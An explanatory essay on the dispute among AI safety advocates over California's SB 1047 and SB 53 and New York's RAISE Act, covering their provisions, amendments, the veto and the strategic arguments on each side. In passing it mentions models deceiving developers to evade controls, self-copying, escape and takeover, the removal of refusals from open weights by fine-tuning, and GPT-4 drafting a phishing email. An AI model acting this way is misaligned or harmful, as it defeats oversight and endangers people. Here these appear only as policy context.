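# Incremental AI safety bills or stronger laws: the dispute among safety advocates from SB 1047 to SB 53

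## What SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to guard against catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Two narrower laws followed in 2025: California's SB 53, also written by Wiener, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act).

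People who feared such catastrophes disagreed about SB 1047. Most AI safety groups backed it, though it was an incremental bill that added limited duties for developers, and its backers thought more would be needed. When the Assembly passed it, Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, called it a light-touch measure that wrote into law what the biggest companies had already promised. Advocates had limited time, money and influence with legislators, and could use them on a bill like this or hold out for much stronger law. A few who took the danger seriously thought even SB 1047 went too far. Much of the dispute was about what the bill would require companies to do, which kept changing as Wiener amended it.

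### SB 1047 as passed

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and more than $100 million of computing power. A company that adapted someone else's covered model by training it further ("fine-tuning") had its own duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. A June analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

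SB 1047 required developers to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

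Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled. It also had to write a safety plan, called a "safety and security protocol" in the bill. The plan had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish the plan, with redactions, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

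Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to replicate its tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill's strongest provision barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, testing and legal compliance, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, which means taking the precautions a sensible developer would take in the same position. A court would have weighed the quality of the company's safety plan, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the company had investigated its risks. A published plan that was visibly weaker than those of the company's rivals would therefore have been evidence against the company.

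From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit report, and have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. An incident needed only to "demonstrably" raise the risk of critical harm, so the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could qualify even if nobody was hurt. Whistleblower protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers, as well as warnings about a dangerous model even if the employer had broken no law. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

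The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained from scratch, the maximum penalties were at least $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

### The August 2024 amendments

Some of these rules were added less than two weeks before the Assembly voted. Calvin summarized the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Many of them match requests from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and proposed a different design. Companies would write and publish their own safety plans, and the state would not judge the contents. Before any harm occurred, the state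 would mostly police companies' honesty. After a catastrophe, a developer whose defective plan had contributed to it would share the liability. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that earlier drafts would have set up to review developers' certifications, advise the attorney general on violations and accredit auditors. Anthropic had opposed the office, arguing that it would have a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Much of the Division's work moved to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, which would update the FLOP thresholds, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, would oversee the agency's work. The agency's rules for auditors would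 be binding, whereas the Division's guidance would have been optional.

Amendments to SB 1047 also removed the threat of perjury. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 text would have required developers to determine before training whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify the determination under penalty of perjury. By June the bill no longer required that determination, but it kept the criminal penalty for false certifications until August. Developers would then have submitted only "statements of compliance", subject to existing law on false documents. Anthropic had also asked for this change.

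A third amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Originally, a safety plan had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The amended bill instead required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid producing one. This shifted the test from the model to the developer's conduct, so a developer that took every sensible precaution and was still surprised by its model would pass, though it might well have failed the original test. Anthropic had not separately asked for this change, but it had objected to the state enforcing "reasonable assurance" before any harm. The bill also adopted Anthropic's proposal to count the quality of the plan as evidence of reasonable care.

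The change to the attorney general's powers probably mattered most. Under the June text, the attorney general could seek the 10 and 30 percent penalties for any violation. After the August amendments, the attorney general could seek them only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, though the bill no longer listed deleting or shutting down a model as remedies. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. So a company that never wrote a safety plan would have risked a court order, but no fine unless the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Critics who later said the amendments had gutted the bill were referring partly to this change.

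Wiener also made several smaller changes that Anthropic had requested. He dropped a rule on uniform pricing, let developers settle the details of tests before release instead of before training, and fixed the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Anthropic did not get 15 days to report incidents, the removal of identity checks on cloud customers, whistleblower rules limited to direct employees, or the removal of a catch-all from the definition of critical harm.

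In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and Anthropic's own version. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign. It thought compliance looked feasible but still worried that auditors, following state rules and checking for something as open-ended as reasonable care, might bring back the pre-harm enforcement that the amendments had removed.

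### The veto

SB 1047 passed each vote by a wide margin. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records votes of 32–1 in the Senate in May, 48–16 in the Assembly on August 28, and 30–9 the next day, when the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill targeted only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he allowed that the state might have to act without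 Congress. He asked for a law grounded in evidence about where AI systems were heading.

The March text of SB 1047 covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, however little computing power it took. By June, the bill had dropped that clause and added a $100 million minimum training cost, which reassured smaller firms but left the bill open to Newsom's first objection. His second objection makes sense for harms that depend on where a system is installed, such as a hospital or a bank. It applies less well to the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a general model that can help design a weapon can do so for anyone with access, whatever its ordinary use.

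### The California Report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose their risk assessments, citing the tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about cancer. It also favored independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary incident reports from users, and protection for whistleblowers who expose dangerous conduct that breaks no law.

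Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations. The Senate gave it final approval by 29–8 on September 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) records Newsom's approval on September 29, exactly a year after his veto of SB 1047.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but most duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework". The plan must describe how they approach dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessment and the risks of using their own models internally, but the law sets no standard for what it must achieve. With each new model, they must publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send California's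 Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Smaller developers above the FLOP line must publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

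Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

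That list was longer in the July text, which made any unauthorized access to model weights reportable, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee also added annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Both provisions were gone by September. The committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and the attorney general lost the power to redefine which developers the law covers. Another change broadened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

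SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing dangerous models, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its link between a company's safety plan and its liability. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) instead includes a finding that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but a finding creates no duty. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), allows up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish or report, makes false statements, or departs from its own plan. For a company at the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

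Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, preferring its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The bill gave the company much of what it had failed to get in 2024, including the 15-day deadline, the exclusion of contractors and the absence of checks on cloud customers. It did not include liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its own proposal. Anthropic's August 2024 letter had also warned that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 partly addresses that concern because a company can be fined for breaking its plan, but a weak plan is easy to follow.

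SB 53 did no more than SB 1047 to cover small models. It kept the 10^26 compute threshold and added a revenue test. Business groups complained that this missed capable models from small firms, and quoted the working group's own caution against thresholds based on a developer's size. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom signed the bill anyway and presented it as a blueprint for other states. That makes it hard to believe he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 because it left out small models.

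### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and that version was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 is. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. It applied to frontier model developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power. It required them to have a safety plan and barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California committee compared RAISE with SB 53 that September and noted RAISE's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

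Governor Kathy Hochul took nearly all the time the law allowed her to act on the RAISE Act, which would have died if she had done nothing by the end of the year. She first proposed replacing almost the whole text with California's. Legislators resisted, and on December 19, 2025 she signed the original bill after they agreed to amend it in the new year. The sponsors introduced the amendments in January 2026.

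Those amendments were based on SB 53. They replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and removed the ban on deployment. They also cut fines to a tenth of their former size, as earlier changes to SB 53 had done. New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers still have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They must describe their safety measures "in detail", while SB 53 asks only for their "approach". A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will oversee the law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

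The table's first column shows SB 1047 as amended on March 20, 2024, six weeks after Wiener introduced it. The last column shows the RAISE Act with the amendments agreed at signing.

| | SB 1047, early text (March 2024) | SB 1047 as passed (August 2024) | SB 53 (September 2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as signed (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Models above 10^26 FLOP, or with similar expected performance | Models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers with over $100 million in total computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million revenue |
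| Main duties | Rule out hazardous capabilities before training, or else adopt a safety plan, safeguards and shutdown ability | Safety plan, shutdown ability, reasonable care, yearly audit from 2026 | Safety plan, report with each new model | Safety plan | Safety plan "in detail", report with each new model |
| Bar on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes, and on training it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
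| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine on developers | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

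## The case for backing a modest bill, and the fear that SB 1047 went too far

SB 1047's backers did not expect it to make advanced AI safe, so they had to explain how it would help. After the August amendments, Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for a few days in 2023, wrote that the bill no longer looked "actively bad" and asked supporters how, step by step, passing it would lead to a safer world. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, answered in *What is SB 1047 for?* (2024) that the bill was insufficient on its own but was one part of a larger system of regulation worth building.

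### How the bill was supposed to lead to stronger rules

The leading developers had volunteered to follow certain safety practices, but they could change their minds, and a future competitor might promise nothing. SB 1047 would have bound all of them. As long as tests for dangerous capabilities showed that models were harmless, developers would carry on as before. Once the tests showed that a model could deceive people, copy itself to other computers or help someone make a biological weapon, the state would ask the company how it knew the model was safe. Raemon expected the company's answer to be poor, which would give officials a reason to stop development until somebody produced a better one. Legislators could later require models to pass stricter tests.

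A company can easily keep a promise that commits it to very little. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that Anthropic's safety policy mostly left its leaders to decide whether a risk was acceptable. OpenAI's was clearer about which capabilities mattered, but gave its leaders about as much freedom. Detailed commitments are burdensome, and a company in a race wants room to change course, so the commenter expected plans that sounded good but contained few specifics. The commenter proposed having officials who could spot evasive plans and a channel for employees to report misleading ones. SB 1047 would at least have made a weak plan a legal risk, which SB 53 does not, so the objection applies more strongly to the law California passed than to the bill Newsom vetoed.

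Judging each company's plan against its rivals' plans could also have backfired. A reader named Neil, commenting on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *In Support of SB 1047*, predicted that every company would file much the same plan, because matching the competition is a good defense in court. If those plans all missed the same risk, every company's safeguards could fail at once. The bill reduced that danger by directing courts to consider how rigorously each company had investigated its own risks, but companies would still have had an incentive to copy each other.

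The alarm has worked roughly as Raemon expected. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), several companies warned in 2025 that their models posed new risks of enabling biological threats, and several found people using their models for cyberattacks. No American law at the time required those companies to convince an official that their safeguards were adequate.

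SB 1047 might not have changed that as much as its backers hoped. Raemon acknowledged that the original bill would have let the attorney general block a model with a bad safety plan, while the amended one needed further political work on this point. An injunction was still possible, but the Board of Frontier Models could only advise. Another commenter doubted that political appointees would judge honestly when it mattered.

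The last step depends on science as well as politics. Raemon thought it fairly tractable to test whether a model has a dangerous capability, but very hard to show that a model with one is still safe. Raemon thought this would take breakthroughs and third-party audits that were more than a "bureaucratic sham".

Supporters disagreed about when the bill would be most useful. One commenter expected it to help mostly after a limited catastrophe, when the state could use it to hold a company liable and tighten standards. Another replied that legislators would act after a disaster anyway, so the bill would add more if no clear warning came. Aaronson thought it would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond in stages. He wrote that it might look like "tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank" to someone who expected a sudden takeover by AI.

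Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, conditionally supported an earlier version of SB 1047. He thought its definition of dangerous models was probably too broad, and would have preferred to focus on harms such as an AI takeover or more than 100 million deaths. He also wanted developers to be exempt from most duties if good tests found nothing hazardous. He would have opposed the bill if he had expected legal challenges to that exemption to succeed even for models as clearly harmless as GPT-4.

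Wiener then removed the exemption altogether, which Greenblatt thought made compliance more expensive without improving safety. He became less sure of the bill but still expected it to do more good than harm. Critics had attacked the sworn certification that the exemption relied on, so by winning this change they probably made the bill more burdensome. Wiener also dropped the clause covering models with similar performance and limited a developer's responsibility for other people's fine-tuning, which was close to two changes Greenblatt had wanted.

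After SB 53 and RAISE, another LessWrong writer, Elizabeth, asked in *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* whether such laws were symbolic, useful in themselves, or groundwork for something else. Raemon, whose reply was mostly about groundwork, argued that the laws established large training runs as the thing to regulate and catastrophic risk as the reason, and that they would prove useful if auditors learned to tell whether a model was safe. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described another possible benefit, that judges could use published safety plans to decide what counts as reasonable care. Raemon's argument depends most on audits, but legislators had removed them from SB 53, so they would have to come from another law.

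### Who backed SB 1047, and why

Three organizations sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was mainly concerned with catastrophe, and Encode Justice was a youth movement that wanted young people to have a say in how AI developed. Scott Alexander explained on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the third, the progressive group Economic Security California Action, wanted the benefits of AI shared widely and contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that academics could use.

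The best-known supporters of SB 1047 were the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. In a letter to state leaders, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it created no licensing system. In a later *Open Letter* (Hinton, Bengio and colleagues), the same four supported SB 813, a bill to provide for independent assessments of AI risk. This fits the groundwork argument, since SB 813 addresses the gap left when audits were dropped from SB 53.

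Some support came from inside the companies, although OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting it. They warned that powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain. The bill would have protected them if they reported dangers at work.

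Hollywood supported SB 1047 for mixed reasons. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom mostly about copied voices and lost jobs, according to Alexander, who thought the union would have backed almost any bill against AI. In a later open letter, artists thanked Newsom for signing two bills on digital replicas of performers and urged him to sign SB 1047 for everyone's sake.

After the veto, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind a much broader bill, which would combine SB 1047 with rules addressing the concerns of unions, actors, disinformation researchers and AI ethicists. Dean Ball, a policy researcher and prominent critic of SB 1047, responded in *What Comes After SB 1047?* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He admitted that the strategy might work, but thought it would turn a generally pro-technology movement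 against technology. He suggested splitting SB 1047 up and pursuing audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately.

Alexander replied that Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably and that the big technology companies had ignored his concessions. He argued that unless Ball could point to opponents whom a slightly weaker bill would win over, advocates should compare Ball's offer with the left's and take the better one. He also noted, with surprise, that two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, had covered the bill sympathetically.

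SB 53 supports part of each argument. It was much weaker than SB 1047 and close to what Ball had proposed, and it won over some critics as well as Newsom, who signed it. But Transformer found that companies still lobbied against it, now complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

### Regulating models instead of uses

Ball's first critique, *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), appeared the week Wiener introduced the bill. Ball argued that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose tool, and that Apple, for example, cannot guarantee that no one will commit a serious crime with a MacBook. He had GPT-4 respond to someone who claimed, in broken English, to be the IT director of a wastewater plant and wanted all employees to reset their passwords. The model wrote a polished email that a hacker could have used to steal those passwords. The harm would depend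 on the plant's defenses, which the model's developer could not know.

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, thought the state should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he favored a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and more safety research. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill. The August amendments did not address Ng's objection. A coalition of opponents acknowledged the changes in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) but still objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

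Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replied in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, that the bill required developers to take reasonable care and did not make them liable for every harm. Alexander added that if terrorists adapted a model, California could hardly rely on them to obey its rules on uses. The MacBook comparison is weakest for weapons, because a laptop doesn't supply the expertise that a would-be weapon maker lacks. It works better for the phishing email, though such an email would matter under the bill only if it led to a critical harm.

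Ball did not want rules for every use either, and after the veto he warned that they would overload ordinary businesses with paperwork. His main disagreement with the backers was about evidence. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he conceded that if models became dangerous enough, the amended bill would be among the lightest remedies. But he did not think they were that dangerous yet, and he wanted laws to respond to known facts rather than the predictions of eminent scientists.

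Calvin replied that a bill takes a year or more to become law, so a legislature that waits for unmistakable evidence will act too late. If the risks turned out to be imaginary, he said, companies would face no liability. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that they would still have to pay for testing and compliance. Calvin compared that cost to insurance and thought it was small next to the cost of training a model.

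In autumn 2025 Ball wrote in *Be It Enacted* that there was now enough real-world evidence that frontier models could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. He proposed a federal transparency law that built on SB 53, along with three years of preemption for several kinds of state AI law. He still opposed detailed government rules on safeguards and wanted courts to handle harms under existing law. SB 1047's backers had recognized the danger before he did, but he did not come to support the bill's remedies.

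### Open models and altered copies

Open-source developers had the most serious practical complaint. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, which can cheaply remove its safeguards. Under the final bill, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over altered copies until someone else's fine-tuning passed the $10 million threshold. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Nick Moran argued that no developer could test for everything that strangers might do with that much money. He also read the bill as setting no such threshold for other changes, such as combining a model with new software. He thought the only safe course would be to keep the weights private.

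The bill's effect on open-weight models mattered to many firms that it didn't cover directly. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that startups often build on models released by companies such as Meta because they cannot afford to train their own. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, made the same case for Stability AI after the August amendments. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who also thought that liability for later uses would hurt open-source development.

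Fei-Fei Li argued that SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would devastate open source. Nancy Pelosi, whose district includes San Francisco, cited Li when she opposed the bill. As passed, however, the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Bengio (2024) replied to Li, calling the bill a light and measured first step.

The $10 million threshold added by the amendments did fix one real defect. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the May text let someone alter another company's model indefinitely without ever becoming responsible for it. Calvin added that the bill covered no existing model, including the largest version of Meta's Llama, which had probably cost well under $100 million to train.

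The backers did not deny that the bill would discourage the open release of a future model that really could help cause a catastrophe. Aaronson imagined a company that finds its model can help anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse and then publishes the weights. Someone removes the refusals with a day of computing, and someone else uses the modified model to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the law should deter the company from publishing the weights. Greenblatt also accepted that the bill would in practice ban open release of hazardous models. People who think open release is worth that risk had good reason to oppose the bill, and only an amendment removing the rule would have satisfied them.

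Few effective altruists or rationalists publicly opposed SB 1047 as too strong, although both communities had done much to build the AI safety movement. Greenblatt had doubts about parts of the bill but supported it overall. One LessWrong commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* thought that keeping models off the market because they could write computer viruses might do more harm than good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who took catastrophic risk seriously, said in June 2024 that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. Social pressure may have kept others quiet. On a podcast with Rozenshtein and Ball after the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier said support for the bill had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the safety community.

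### Big companies, small companies and the cost of the bill

Ball and others also worried about regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to shut out competitors. Under the bill's original text, an efficient startup might have faced the same duties as Google, but the $100 million minimum largely fixed that problem. Alexander thought the rest of the argument was refuted by the fact that OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought the bill.

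Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and Y Combinator, which funds young startups, campaigned against the bill on behalf of small companies. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quoted Andreessen Horowitz's claim that it would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. A later *Open Letter* from Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the claim almost word for word and had 228 signatories. Opponents also warned that developers could go to jail. Mowshowitz replied in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* that the perjury penalty applied only to deliberate lies. The August amendments removed that penalty.

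Alexander checked the stock market for signs that investors expected the bill to do serious harm. Prediction markets had given it about a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so if investors did expect this, the veto should have raised AI share prices. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq overall. This is evidence that the bill would not have been a disaster for the largest companies. It is weak evidence about startups or open-source projects, which have no share price, and one day's trading could easily hide a small effect.

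### Whether California should act at all

OpenAI said in 2024 that it opposed SB 1047 because Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. Lofgren's congressional committee was already working on AI, and Ball noted that a state would handle sensitive information about biological and nuclear weapons. Aaronson agreed that a federal law would be better but saw almost no chance of one soon. OpenAI weakened its argument by supporting another California bill that summer, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content.

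OpenAI tried a different approach with SB 53. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that federal agencies could run security tests that a state could not. The federal agreements were voluntary, however, so under his proposal a company's promise could have taken the place of a legal duty, the reverse of Raemon's chain. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in Transformer, said the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation and suspected that it simply wanted fewer bills. OpenAI endorsed four California AI safety bills in September 2026 (Nair,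 2026).

Many opponents seemed to care less about the bill's text than about what would follow it. Calvin thought they feared a first step toward shutting AI development down, and Ball questioned whether this "light attack" on the digital economy would be the last. The fear had some basis, since Raemon valued the bill because it could lead to stronger rules. Aaronson answered that the same argument would rule out any AI regulation.

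In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, which the Institute for Law and AI published in June 2025, the law professor Peter Salib criticized Ball, Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein for supporting targeted rules on catastrophic risk in principle but opposing SB 1047 or RAISE. Salib accepted many of their criticisms, such as vague terms and overstretched state enforcers, but pointed out that these apply to almost any law. He added that vague standards can even be useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions. He also argued that one state's safety law could not create a conflicting patchwork when no other state had one. In his view, critics should reject such a bill only if they could describe a better one and had reason to expect Congress to offer it, because otherwise the likely result was a worse law or none.

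Ball had a better answer to Salib by the end of that summer. He told Transformer that SB 53 would do little to calm most Americans' worries about AI but could still be worth doing. Opposing SB 1047 had led to a bill that someone with his views preferred, though it was weaker than what supporters of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care had wanted.

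## The case for holding out for stronger laws

People who thought SB 1047 too weak could oppose it, endorse it while asking for more, or leave it alone and work on something else. Nearly all the safety advocates who called the bill weak endorsed it anyway. Newsom was the most prominent person to reject it for doing too little, and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, doubted that anyone in the world shared the governor's objection about small models. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed out that a more expansive bill had "even less chance of passing". That is a good reason not to kill a weak bill in the hope of a better one, but it is a weaker argument against people who would let the bill pass and work on something else, or who wanted its backers to write a different bill from the start.

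### Where the pause campaigners stood

Groups that want a pause in the development of more powerful AI had the most reason to find SB 1047 inadequate, since it would have let companies keep building larger models. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, still campaigned for it. In *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!*, Elmore and De Simone (2024) urged Californians to lobby for the bill before its hearing in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. They called it "extremely important for us to pass" and warned that watering it down would be a significant blow to safety. Wiener's amendments weakened it three days later, but on August 20 Elmore was still helping readers find the campaign's materials.

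The Future of Life Institute, which had organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, also supported the bill. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), called for legislation at the state, federal and global levels. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* quoted a description of the bill as "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the risk, but still treated the veto as a serious setback.

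The position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is harder to classify. Its president, Nate Soares, thought SB 1047 had not helped the public debate and had possibly done it a lot of harm. He had wanted the bill's backers to write a different one, but that does not mean he wanted SB 1047 to fail. PauseAI's and MIRI's positions on SB 53 are less clear.

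### Whether SB 1047 should have been about extinction

Soares made his case in a 2025 online exchange about how to talk to politicians. He had noticed that people who privately feared superintelligence often talked to officials about something else, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, because they expected officials to be more receptive. He thought this was a grave mistake, and that SB 1047 was an example of it. The bill never plainly stated that AI might be on course to kill everyone. Soares acknowledged that Wiener might really have wanted to address smaller disasters too, and commended him for trying. But he guessed that the drafters would have written a very different bill if they had believed that the world already saw the race to superintelligence as insane.

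Soares thought this had several bad effects. A politician who read the bill could conclude that annual safety reports would mostly take care of the problem. They could also conclude that serious people did not talk about extinction, so the bill may have helped keep the Overton window (the range of proposals that politicians treat as respectable) where it was. The bill may also have made enemies. Soares suggested that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance had hardened against what they saw as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, and that the Democrats Newsom and Pelosi had settled into opposition too. More generally, he worried that advocates who ask for action on bioweapons one year and announce the end of the world the next will lose credibility.

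Soares thought the bill should have said openly that it addressed a danger scientists and industry leaders had described, and that its rules should have been designed around that danger. He recalled giving this advice at the time and saying that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the conversation, though he warned that he might be remembering this in his own favor. His evidence that politicians could handle hearing about the danger openly came mostly from his own experience. He had begun meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and their reception helped persuade him that the world was ready for the book he then wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

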